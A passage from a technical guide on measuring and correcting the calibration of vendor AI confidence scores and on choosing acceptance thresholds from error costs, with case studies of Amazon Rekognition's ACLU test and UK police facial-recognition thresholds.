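labelled items. For a rate of 95% and a margin of 2 points, this is 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0004, or about 456. A margin of 1 point takes four times as many, about 1,825. A rate of 90% with a margin of 2 points takes about 864. The formula doesn't work for rates very close to 100%, where a simpler rule is more useful: if none of 300 accepted totals is wrong, the true error rate could still be about 1%.

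These figures assume that the items are independent. If 50 of the invoices come from one supplier whose layout confuses the service, the service may get all 50 wrong for the same reason, so those errors count for much less than 50 separate observations. A crude remedy is to limit the number of invoices per supplier, but this makes the sample less representative unless the company corrects for it with weights.

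The formula also gives the number of labels for one group, not for the whole sample. Only a tenth of the company's invoices score 0.80, so it would have to label about 4,560 random invoices to get 456 of them. It is cheaper to oversample the scores that matter for the decision. If the company is unsure whether to put its threshold at 0.80 or 0.90, it can split the same 1,000 labels differently:

| Score | Invoices in a month | Labelled | Invoices each label stands for | Correct |
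|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 6,000 | 100 | 60 | 88 |
| 0.90 | 2,000 | 400 | 5 | 296 |
| 0.80 | 1,000 | 400 | 2.5 | 272 |
| 0.50 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 48 |

The accuracy within each group needs no adjustment, but the 70.4% accuracy for the whole sample does, because the sample contains a disproportionate number of doubtful invoices. To estimate accuracy across all traffic, the company weights each labelled invoice by the number of invoices it represents, which gives 7,920 correct totals out of 10,000, or 79.2%.

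Oversampling narrows the interval for the 0.90 group from 68–80% to 69–78%, but it widens the interval for the 0.98 group from 85–90% to 80–93% and increases the margin on the overall rate from about 2.5 points to 4.1. It is therefore a good choice for setting a threshold but a poor one for estimating total errors, most of which may come from the large group of high scores.

### Expected calibration error and the Brier score

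Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of items in group $m$, $N$ is the total number of items, $\text{acc}_m$ is the share correct in the group and $\text{conf}_m$ is its mean score. For the random sample of 1,000 invoices, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.1 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.106, so the scores are off by about 11 percentage points on average.

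The Brier score doesn't need groups. It is the mean squared difference between each item's score $p_i$ and its outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct total and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

In the 0.98 group, each of the 528 correct totals adds 0.02² = 0.0004 and each of the 72 wrong ones adds 0.98² = 0.9604. Adding up all four groups and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.161.

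A low ECE doesn't show that a score is useful. Returning 0.792 for every invoice would give an ECE of zero, as with the constant score in the first section. *Knowing the Store* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI agents, reports a constant score with an ECE of 0.0000 on questions with a base rate of 5.95%. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compared a small model's stated confidence with a signal from inside the model. On clean images, the reliability diagrams, which plot the share correct against the score, looked the same for both. But the AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.49 for the stated confidence, no better than guessing, and 0.92 for the internal signal.

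ECE also hides errors that cancel within a group. Suppose half of the 200 invoices that score 0.90 are in English and half in German, and the service correctly reads 92 of the English totals and 56 of the German ones. The table shows only the combined 74%, although 0.90 is about right for English and far too high for German. Differences like this occur in commercial services. *Toxic Bias* (2023) found that Perspective API rated German text as more toxic, and *From One to Many* (2024) found that it scored 34 of 50 hateful sentences higher in Portuguese translation than in English.

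A model's calibration can also differ between harmful and harmless content. Hu's *Safety-Flag*, a July 2026 test of language models as content moderators, found that Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. It flagged 85% of the harmless items. The pooled ECE was 0.368 because half of the test items were harmful. On a forum where 5% of posts are harmful, the pooled ECE could be close to 0.70.

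In small samples, ECE is usually above zero even for a perfectly calibrated score. With 20 items in each group and a true rate of 80%, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.07. If an integrator tests two services on 200 items each, the difference in their ECE may be due to chance. ECE also depends on where the groups begin and end, so two published figures are comparable only if the researchers formed the groups in the same way.

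The Brier score avoids the grouping problem, but it mixes calibration with how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. *Probability calibration*, a guide from the widely used programming library scikit-learn, warns that a model with a lower Brier score can be worse calibrated. In the invoice example, only 0.013 of the 0.161 comes from the gaps between score and accuracy, while 0.149 comes from having right and wrong totals in the same group. The constant score of 0.792 would have a Brier score of 0.165, so the service's raw scores are barely better than giving every total the same score. Neither measure replaces the table, and an integrator with several languages or types of customer should make a table for each.

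### Recalibration

Once the company has the table, it can replace the vendor's scores with better ones. Of the three standard methods, those that can reshape the scores more freely need more labels.

Temperature scaling fits one number, $T$. For a score $s$ on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a total is right, it takes the logarithm of the odds, divides by $T$ and converts the result back with the sigmoid function $\sigma$ from the first section:

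$$s' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s}\right)$$

The usual $T$ is the value that minimises the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. For the 1,000 invoices, this is about 1.97. Rounding it to 2 simplifies the arithmetic, because dividing the logarithm of the odds by 2 is the same as taking the square root of the odds. A score of 0.90 has odds of 9 to 1, which become 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75.

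| Vendor's score | After temperature scaling | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.875 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 0.750 | 0.74 |
| 0.80 | 0.667 | 0.68 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.48 |

The ECE falls from 0.106 to 0.008, but the Brier score falls only from 0.161 to 0.149. These figures slightly overstate the improvement because $T$ was chosen and tested on the same invoices. Hu avoided this by fitting the temperature on half the items and measuring the error on the other half.

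Temperature scaling always leaves 0.50 at 0.50, so it can't correct a score that is too high throughout its range. For example, the base-rate correction in the first section turns 0.50 into 0.10 for a shop where 10% of photographs show weapons, and no value of $T$ can make that change.

Logistic scaling, or Platt scaling, adds a second number that moves all the scores up or down:

$$s' = \sigma\!\left(a\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s} + b\right)$$

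With $a = 1$ and $b = \ln(1/9)$, this is exactly the base-rate correction for the shop. According to scikit-learn, the method is most effective for small samples but can have trouble when one outcome is much rarer than the other. It also assumes a particular S-shaped curve. If a vendor's scores are accurate at 0.60 and 0.99 but too high in between, two numbers can't describe the error. (Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log odds, so the integrator has to move them slightly inwards before using either method.)

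Isotonic regression assumes only that the share of correct results never falls as the score rises. It finds the rising series of steps that best fits the outcomes. For the invoices, it would return the observed shares, 0.88, 0.74, 0.68 and 0.48, because they already rise with the score. If 76 of the 100 totals at 0.80 had been correct, a higher share than the 74% at 0.90, the method would have merged the two groups and given both 224/300, or 0.747.

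This flexibility makes isotonic regression sensitive to chance. If the 30 highest-scoring items in the sample are all correct, it gives such scores a probability of 1, which 30 items are too few to justify. According to scikit-learn's guide, isotonic regression does at least as well as logistic scaling once there are about 1,000 labels. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) tried isotonic regression with only the 5 to 15 labelled examples in a prompt. It reduced the average ECE of three models from 0.181 to 0.111, while a small calibration model they trained on other tasks reduced it to 0.054.

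Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, criticise logistic scaling for a different reason. They had language models rate texts for qualities such as politeness, and counted a rating as correct if it was close enough to a human one. Logistic scaling often cut the ECE from above 0.4 to below 0.03, but compressed the scores into a narrow range around the overall share of correct ratings. They prefer temperature scaling because it kept the scores further apart, but a narrow range is appropriate when the original score barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Their own figures also favour logistic scaling. For Qwen2.5 7B's logprobs, it lowered the ECE from 0.194 to 0.032 and the Brier score from 0.261 to 0.211, while temperature scaling lowered them only to 0.183 and 0.250.

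None of the three methods improves the ranking. Temperature scaling and logistic scaling keep the scores in the same order (as long as $T$ and $a$ are positive), and isotonic regression can only change the order by making some different scores equal. To change the order in other ways, the company needs additional information, such as the language of each invoice. A separate function for each language would turn a 0.90 into 0.92 for English invoices and 0.56 for German ones, but the company would have to collect enough labels in both languages.

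Recalibration also makes old thresholds obsolete. After temperature scaling, no invoice scores above 0.875, so a rule that accepts totals scoring 0.90 or higher would accept none. In *Knowing the Store*, one set of recalibrated scores never exceeded 0.375. If the vendor replaces the model, the fitted function can become obsolete too (see "Detecting a change and repairing the system").

### How well calibrated logprobs are

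The best-known evidence on language models comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI tested the model on part of MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. The ECE rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after post-training, and the post-trained model is the one customers get.

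Models can differ widely in how often they are right at a similar confidence score. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right 55% of the time.

Newer studies find the same effect of post-training in other models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models with their instruction-tuned versions. On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and the ECE by 13.1. The chat format that most people use added another 2.7 points to the ECE. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) tested five model families on multiple-choice questions and found that many tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all the probability on one label, whatever the question.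 Like stated confidence scores that bunch together, these probabilities leave an integrator few thresholds to choose from.

Tests of commercial models' logprobs are rarer. Dhar and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash four classification tasks, including medical exam questions and deciding when to call a software tool. They ran each task five times, with 200 questions per run and five to eight labelled examples in each prompt. The average ECE was 0.122 with randomly chosen examples and 0.102 with examples similar to the question. They then fitted a temperature to the examples already in each prompt, which required no further labels. This lowered the average ECE to between 0.066 and 0.082, depending on the variant.

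But one variant worsened calibration on the medical questions, raising ECE from 0.090 to 0.127 with similar examples. Temperature scaling also worsened calibration on a task where another model, Qwen3.5 9B, was already well calibrated. Guo and colleagues had found the method surprisingly effective on older image classifiers, but they could fit it on far more than a handful of examples. An integrator should therefore compare the scores before and after recalibration on fresh labels, and keep the originals if they were better.

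Hu tested moderation decisions on about 1,400 items from seven public benchmarks, half of them harmful. GPT-4.1 mini was right 84.7% of the time, and its logprobs had an expected calibration error of 0.146. Six open-weight models were all overconfident, and fitting one temperature per model cut their calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Hu also included the newer GPT-5.4 mini but couldn't get logprobs for it. Researchers face the same restrictions as integrators, so these tests are better evidence about models from 2025 than about GPT-6.

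### Independent tests of commercial services

Document services have the most encouraging results. In *Confidence-Aware Document OCR Error Detection* (2024), Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues ran three commercial services and several open-source programs on about 2,300 receipts, forms and other business documents. They compared each piece of recognised text with the correct version and calculated the ECE over ten groups of scores. The table shows results for one public set of receipts and a private set of documents that the vendors could not have trained on.

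| Service | Receipts: share of text pieces with an error | Receipts: ECE | Private documents: share with an error | Private documents: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 3.9% | 0.011 | 2.0% | 0.021 |
| Microsoft Azure | 4.5% | 0.020 | 1.5% | 0.025 |
| Google | 9.9% | 0.023 | 1.2% | 0.036 |
| EasyOCR (open source) | 50.4% | 0.103 | 75.6% | 0.174 |
| PaddleOCR (open source) | 20.6% | 0.115 | 19.7% | 0.117 |

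Across all four sets of documents, the commercial services had an ECE between 0.011 and 0.036. This is much better than the logprobs above, but partly because the task was easy. If Google's service had reported 100% confidence in everything on the private documents, its ECE would have equaled its error rate of 0.012, a third of its actual 0.036. The results for receipts are better evidence that the scores carry information, because all three services had a lower ECE than they would have had by always reporting 100%.

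Azure's text recognition did far worse on cheques. *CARLAR Influence* (Choi, Paul and Singh, 2026) tested it on 243 cheques, selected because the amounts in figures and in words differed or one was missing from the labels. The ECE was between 0.30 and 0.48, depending on the field and the run. These values exaggerate the problem, because the researchers counted missing confidence scores as zero and the cheques were unusual. The scores still distinguished correct amounts from incorrect ones well. In one run, accepting an amount in figures only if its score was at least 0.9 kept 58% of the cheques and raised accuracy from 92.2% to 98.6%. An integrator could use such scores to choose which cheques to review, but not to estimate how many errors remain.

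For speech, *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024) compared vendors' average confidence with their word error rates. Google's confidence tended to be too high and Microsoft's too low. AssemblyAI's matched its accuracy on average, though according to the study this could be a coincidence. Averages per vendor are weaker evidence than a reliability table because a service can be overconfident on noisy recordings and underconfident on clear ones, yet still have an average that matches its accuracy.

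Moderation services have had less scrutiny of this kind. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five commercial services, including OpenAI's and Amazon's. All five missed too much implicit hate speech and wrongly flagged too much counter-speech, but the audit measured these errors rather than calibration. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured calibration but left out commercial services because their scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability". Among the nine open-weight moderation models they tested, the best had an average ECE of 0.144 on users' prompts. That model's ECE ranged from 0.044 on one set of prompts to 0.338 on another, so a result from someone else's test set may not hold for a developer's own data.

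No one appears to have published an independent test of OpenAI's 2024 claim that its moderation scores now represent probabilities more accurately. Such a test would be cheap, since the service is free and Hu has released the benchmark's item lists and labels. An integrator could have a first reliability table within a day, but it would describe a mix in which half of the items are harmful, with harm defined by the benchmark labels rather than by the integrator.

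## Setting the threshold

A reliability table shows how often outputs with a given score are right. The integrator still has to decide at which scores its system should accept an output, reject it or send it to a person. Some vendors set a threshold themselves and return a yes-or-no flag with the scores, so an integrator can follow the flag or choose its own threshold.

### The vendor's flag

OpenAI's moderation service can flag content at scores that look low. In the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer reported that it flagged an image for violence with a score of 0.35. The developer wanted to publish harmless pictures that contain a weapon or a skull, and asked whether to ignore any flag with a score below 0.50. Another user replied that OpenAI doesn't publish its cut-offs, that they aren't 0.50, and that OpenAI probably tuned them by hand.

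The hand-tuning is a guess, but a cut-off below 0.50 would make sense even if the scores were perfectly calibrated. A vendor that considers a missed case of violence worse than a false alarm should flag content even when the probability of violence is well below 0.50. A developer who ignored every flag below 0.50 would be replacing OpenAI's judgement about the two mistakes with the assumption that they are equally bad.

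Developers can estimate OpenAI's cut-offs from their own logs. In each category, the cut-off should lie between the highest unflagged score and the lowest flagged score. If an unflagged score is higher than a flagged one, OpenAI has changed the model or the cut-off between the two requests, or the flag depends on something besides the score. Even if the estimate is exact, a shop that sells kitchen knives may want a different cut-off from OpenAI's.

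The developer also considered separate thresholds for each category, with zero tolerance for harassment and for sexual content involving minors. Separate thresholds are a good idea, but these two would never block an image because OpenAI checks both categories only in text. Both scores are exactly 0 in the results the developer posted.

OpenAI has since begun to return moderation scores along with its language models' replies. In *New feature*, a forum thread about this option, someone who appears to be on OpenAI's staff writes that the scores should help developers enforce their own policies, for example by withholding a reply whose scores exceed "a chosen threshold". The model writes its reply whatever the scores are, so a reply over the threshold is withheld only if the developer's code checks the scores before showing it to a user.

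### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose that at the company that pays supplier invoices, a clerk's review costs 2 dollars and paying a wrong total costs 40 dollars on average, mostly in staff time to recover the money. If a total has a probability $p$ of being right, accepting it without review has an expected cost of $(1-p) \times 40$ dollars. Accepting is cheaper than reviewing when

$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{error}} < C_{\text{review}}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > 1 - \frac{C_{\text{review}}}{C_{\text{error}}}$$

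With these costs, the threshold is 1 − 2/40 = 0.95.

The probability in the formula has to be the real one, not the vendor's score. If totals scored 0.95 are right only 85% of the time, each one the company accepts costs 0.15 × 40 = 6 dollars in expected errors, three times the cost of a review. In the previous section's example, totals scored 0.98 were right 88% of the time, and there were 6,000 of them a month. A threshold of 0.95 on the raw scores would accept them all, and the errors would cost 28,800 dollars a month, compared with 12,000 dollars to review them. With that service, the company should review every invoice, unless a wrong payment costs it less than 2/0.12, or about 17 dollars.

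A score that is too low does less damage than one that is too high. If totals scored 0.90 are really right 99% of the time, the company reviews them needlessly and wastes 1.60 dollars on each, the 2 dollars for the clerk minus the 40 cents in expected errors that the review prevents. That waste can't exceed the 2 dollars a review costs, while an overstated score can let through an error that costs the full 40 dollars. An integrator that hasn't yet tested a score should therefore start with a threshold that is too strict.

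The formula also assumes that clerks catch every error. If they miss a share $m$ of the wrong totals, a review prevents less damage and the threshold falls to

$$p > 1 - \frac{C_{\text{review}}}{(1-m)\,C_{\text{error}}}$$

The threshold is 0.9375 if clerks miss a fifth of the errors and 0.90 if they miss half. Lowering the threshold is the right response to poor reviewing only if the reviewing can't be improved.

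Few companies lose the same amount on every mistake. If a wrong total costs 10 dollars on a small invoice and 400 on a large one, the thresholds are 0.80 and 0.995. The second threshold would be hard to use, because the company would need about 600 labelled totals at that score, all correct, to support a claim of 99.5% accuracy. It is simpler to send all large invoices to a clerk, whatever their scores.

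### Choosing a cut-off for scores that aren't probabilities

An integrator with labelled outcomes can choose a good threshold without converting scores to probabilities. Suppose the company tries a second document service, which scores each total from 0 to 1,000 and doesn't define the scale. The company labels 1,000 random invoices and calculates what each cut-off would have cost, at 2 dollars for each review and 40 dollars for each wrong total it accepts. Precision here is the share of accepted totals that are right, and recall is the share of right totals that the company accepts.

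| Score group | Invoices | Correct in the group | Precision if the company accepts this group and all above | Recall | Total cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 to 1,000 | 500 | 495 (99%) | 99.0% | 54% | 1,200 |
| 800 to 899 | 200 | 194 (97%) | 98.4% | 76% | 1,040 |
| 700 to 799 | 100 | 90 (90%) | 97.4% | 86% | 1,240 |
| 600 to 699 | 100 | 80 (80%) | 95.4% | 94% | 1,840 |
| Below 600 | 100 | 50 (50%) | 90.9% | 100% | 3,640 |

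The cheapest cut-off is 800. Reviewing everything would cost 2,000 dollars, so the service saves the company nearly half.

The cost formula applies to each group of totals separately, so the figure of 0.95 is easy to misapply. A manager might ask for the lowest cut-off at which 95% of all accepted totals are right, which is 600. That cut-off costs 1,840 dollars instead of 1,040, because the very accurate totals at the top raise the average enough to let in a group in which one total in five is wrong. That group should go to the clerks, however accurate the totals above it are.

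Chance also affects the choice of cut-off. The 95% interval for the group from 700 to 799 runs from 83% to 94%, which is below the break-even point of 95%, so the company can be fairly confident that those totals need review. The interval for the group from 800 to 899 runs from 94% to 99% and includes the break-even point, so a cut-off of 900 might be slightly better or slightly worse. The company should still measure the cost again on fresh invoices, because the cheapest of several cut-offs in one sample tends to look cheaper than it is.

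It is hard to put a dollar value on some mistakes. The shop that screens customers' photographs may instead decide that it must catch 95% of the weapons, and then look for the highest threshold that does so. Measuring a recall of 95% to within 4 points takes about 114 photographs of weapons. If 1% of uploads show one, the shop would have to label about 11,400 random photographs to find that many. It can label fewer by sampling more heavily among high scores, but it also has to label some low-scoring photographs, because the missed weapons are among them.

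### Two thresholds with a person between them

The shop has three options for each photograph: publish it, hide it or have an employee look at it. Suppose a review costs $r$, wrongly hiding a harmless photograph costs $H$ and publishing a weapon costs $W$. If $p$ is the probability that the photograph shows a weapon and the employee is always right, the cheapest policy is to

- publish when $p < r/W$,
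- hide when $p > 1 - r/H$, and
- review everything in between.

If a review costs 50 cents, wrongly hiding a photograph costs 5 dollars ($H$) and wrongly publishing one costs 50 dollars ($W$), the shop should publish photographs that score below 0.01, hide those above 0.90 and review the rest. Without reviewers, it would need a single threshold of $H/(H+W)$, or about 0.09, and would hide many harmless photographs. The review band is wide because a review costs much less than either mistake. The band narrows as reviews become more expensive and disappears when a review costs $HW/(H+W)$, here about 4.55 dollars.

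A review band helps most when the score is only moderately reliable. The developer whose image scored 0.35 for violence can have someone look at the picture instead of deciding whether 0.35 is acceptable.

Often a company has a fixed number of reviewers, which determines the threshold. With the second document service, the company would like to review every total that scores below 800, which is 3,000 of its 10,000 invoices a month. If its clerks have time for only 2,000, it has to lower the threshold to 700 and accept another 1,000 totals without review, of which 100 are wrong. These errors cost 4,000 dollars, so it would be worth paying up to 4 dollars, twice the usual price, for each of the 1,000 extra reviews.

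A fixed capacity also means that the threshold moves with the workload. If the number of invoices doubles in December and the clerks still review the 3,000 with the lowest scores, they reach only half of the totals that score between 600 and 699. The company pays the other half unchecked, even though a fifth of them are wrong. Someone who watches only the length of the queue won't notice, because it is no longer than usual. When clerks can't review every invoice that needs it, they should start with those that have the highest expected loss (the probability of an error multiplied by its cost) instead of the lowest score. An invoice for 50,000 dollars with a 1% chance of being wrong can deserve attention before one for 30 dollars with a 40% chance.

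### Round numbers and defaults

Many developers don't calculate a threshold. For *Interpreting Cloud Computer Vision Pain-Points*, Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2020) collected 1,425 questions about Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM's vision services from the programming help site Stack Overflow. About a third concerned error messages, 22% were about how to do something with the service, and 15% were requests for advice on good practice. In this last group, a developer whose software was supposed to act when the service detected a banana with enough confidence asked, "how can I confidently define and validate the threshold value for each item?" Other developers didn't know what the score meant.

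The researchers conclude that developers have a shallow understanding of the technology behind these services. The percentages are rough because the people who sorted the questions agreed only moderately more often than chance. The study also doesn't count questions about thresholds separately. It dates from 2019 and includes only developers who realised they had a problem, so it would miss a developer who copied a threshold from a tutorial and never checked the results.

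Tutorials tend to use round numbers. Dong, writing for Google, suggests accepting a label when the model's confidence exceeds a level "like 90%", without deriving the figure. Any threshold $t$ implies a view about costs, though, and the formula above can be turned around to find it:

$$\frac{C_{\text{error}}}{C_{\text{review}}} = \frac{1}{1-t}$$

If the score is calibrated, a threshold of 0.90 is right when a wrong acceptance costs ten times as much as a review. A threshold of 0.80 implies that it costs five times as much, and 0.99 implies a hundred times, so raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.99 multiplies the implied cost of an error by ten.

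Coral, the commenting system for news sites, by default publishes comments without review if they score below 0.8 for toxicity. This may suit some publishers, but only because the error in the score happens to offset the high threshold. By the same calculation, if the score were a real probability, the default would make sense only if publishing a toxic comment were at most 1.25 times as bad as having a moderator read it. But on a site where 5% of comments are toxic, a score of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of about 17%, as an earlier section showed, so the default implies that publishing a toxic comment is nearly six times as bad as having a moderator read it.

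### Amazon Rekognition and the 80% default

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) showed that a default threshold can produce false matches when used for a purpose it doesn't suit. It used Rekognition, Amazon's image service, to compare photographs of all 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 public mugshots. The test used the default match settings and cost 12.33 dollars, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon facial recognition falsely matched 28 in Congress with mugshots*. *Amazon's facial recognition tool misidentified 28 members of Congress in ACLU test* (Suppe, 2018) reports that the default threshold was 80%. Rekognition matched 28 members to mugshots of other people.

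The 28 legislators falsely matched included Republicans and Democrats, men and women, and people of all ages, according to the ACLU's own account, *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018). WHYY's *Facial recognition software wrongly identifies 28 lawmakers as crime suspects* reports that people of colour made up 20% of Congress but 39% of the false matches. That works out at about 11 of 107 members of colour (10%) and 17 of 428 others (4%). These counts are small, and the result also depends on whose mugshots were in the database.

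A spokeswoman for Amazon Web Services replied that the ACLU should have used a higher threshold. She said 80% was acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" and other social media uses, but not for the ACLU's use. Amazon recommended 99% for police work.

Amazon and the ACLU agreed that an 80% confidence threshold was wrong for identifying suspects, but disagreed about whose mistake it was. Amazon could fairly say that the test didn't follow its advice for police. The ACLU could reply that it had tested the product as customers receive it, and that a police force that kept the default would have got the same results. A vendor may therefore consider its own default unsuitable for some customers, but the default still applies until they change it.

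The test also shows how the number of comparisons affects a threshold. Checking 535 people against 25,000 photographs takes about 13.4 million comparisons. If each of the 28 members had one false match, the service was wrong in only about two comparisons per million, but one search in 19 returned someone else's photograph. In a database of 19 million photographs, the same error rate would produce about 40 false matches per search.

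Neither the ACLU's result nor Amazon's reply is enough to choose a threshold for police. The ACLU's test was designed to count false matches, so it doesn't show how many real suspects a search would miss at 99%. A test of the software used by British police measured both kinds of mistake.

### The threshold for British police searches

UK police can search about 19 million custody photographs, taken when people are detained, for a face from a security camera or a phone. The photographs are in the Police National Database, and Cognitec supplies the search software. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software for the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, using photographs of 401 volunteers to search a database of about 180,000 images. In some searches the volunteer was in the database, and the laboratory counted how often the software found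 the right person. In others the volunteer was absent, so any match was false.

| Threshold | Right person found | False match, everyone | False match, Black women | False match, Black men | False match, white women | False match, white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
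| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women produced false matches nearly 100 times as often as searches for white women. The exact ratio is uncertain because white women had so few false matches, but the laboratory found statistically significant differences between Black and white people and between Black women and Black men. Raising the threshold to 0.85 removes most of the false matches and lowers the rate of correct matches by only 1.6 percentage points. On these figures alone, the higher threshold seems clearly better.

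Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, a December 2025 investigation by Wilding and Boffey. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, raised the threshold to a level that made the bias much smaller. A month later it reversed the decision because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The council's documents show that the share of searches with at least one possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. In them, the council acknowledged that the higher threshold significantly reduced bias, but wrote that it had "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

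It isn't clear how many useful leads the police lost. A search counts towards the 56% if it returns anyone at all, including the wrong person. If the laboratory's results held in practice, a moderately higher threshold would have removed few correct matches, and most of the missing leads would have been false. But the volunteers' photographs were in focus and generally of good quality, and the laboratory warns that scores can change with image quality. A blurred picture of the right person may score well below 0.85, so the police may have lost real suspects. The council could find out by checking how many matches at each score were the right person in a sample of past searches. The documents that Wilding and Boffey quote don't include these figures.

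The laboratory's false match rates also probably understate the rates for the real database, which is about 100 times as large as the one in the test. If every additional 180,000 photographs carried the same independent risk, a rate of 0.2% would grow to roughly 19%, and 2.7% would grow to more than 90%. The real increase is probably smaller, because false matches tend to involve the same few faces. Still, a force can't take a threshold from the laboratory's table and expect the same results.

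The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police use, but the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test suggests that it is about 0.80 or lower. The *Summary* gives the share of correct matches at the operational setting as over 99%, and in the laboratory's results the share is that high only at those thresholds.

The Home Office's main defence is that people make the decisions. A trained operator examines the results, an investigating officer reviews any match, and officers must look for other evidence before acting. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of London police's use of the technology, replied that convenience is "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing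 that nobody had told it about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

In terms of the cost formula, the forces were arguing for a low threshold because review takes little effort and catches the errors. Events since then have weakened the claim that review catches the errors. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) describes the arrest in January 2026 of Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, for a burglary in a town more than 100 miles away that he had never visited. He spent 10 hours in a cell. Thames Valley Police acknowledged that bias in the software may have contributed, but denied racial profiling because officers had compared the images themselves before the arrest. The officers' review had therefore failed to catch the error. In November 2025, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom officers had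 wrongly arrested after he appeared 32nd in a list of possible matches.

Two cases don't show how often reviewers fail, but an official inspection in November 2026 found wider problems. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that some investigators didn't know that a match is only a lead and requires further enquiries. Some didn't always make enough enquiries, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on the match. The inspectors also found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the police chiefs, said the police remain committed to using it ethically and proportionately.

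CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that police ran 291,341 of these searches in the year to March 2026, and that 74% returned at least one possible match. The share was 56% before the brief increase in the threshold. A lower threshold, a larger database or better images could explain the rise, but the published figures don't show which. Reviewers had about 216,000 searches with possible matches to assess.

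In this case, a wrong match mostly harms the person whose photograph is in the database, while a missed suspect is a loss to the police. An organisation that counts only its own losses will choose too low a threshold, even with perfect data. The same can happen with a shop or a publisher that wrongly hides customers' posts, because the customers bear part of the loss. An integrator that uses the cost formula should include these losses to others in $C_{\text{error}}$.

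The government now plans to regulate the searches by law. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, proposes an independent body with powers to monitor police use of facial recognition and enforce standards. The Home Office has also bought new search software from the company Idemia and expected to start using it in 2026. Another Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that this software has settings with high accuracy and no significant differences between demographic groups, and that police can change the settings nationally if monitoring shows they need to. The National Physical Laboratory warns that thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable, so the police will have to choose a new threshold for this software.

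## How vendor updates change scores, and what has gone wrong

A police force that buys new search software knows it needs a new threshold. Most integrators get no such warning, because the vendor replaces the model without changing the interface. Their code then keeps applying the old threshold to scores from a model they have never tested.

The damage, and the work of repairing it, depends on what changed:

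| What changes | Example | Does a new threshold fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| The scale, but not the order | Every photograph that scored 0.80 now scores 0.92 | Yes |
| The order | A toy sword used to score below a real knife and now scores above it | Only partly |
| The labels | The service stops returning "weapon" and returns "knife" or "firearm" instead | No, because the shop's code looks for "weapon" |
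| The fields | The response no longer contains a score | No |

If a vendor points an alias at another model, all four can happen at once under the same model name.

### Same ranking, three times the queue

Suppose a forum receives 100,000 posts a day and sends its moderators every post that scores 0.80 or higher. That is 2% of posts, or 2,000 a day, and 1,500 of them break the rules. The vendor then releases a new model that triples the odds behind every score. A score of 0.80 has odds of 4 to 1, which become 12 to 1, so it rises to 0.923. A score of 0.571 has odds of 4 to 3, which become 4 to 1, so it rises to 0.80. If 4% of posts used to score between 0.571 and 0.80, the share sent to moderators grows from 2% to 6%, or from 2,000 posts a day to 6,000.

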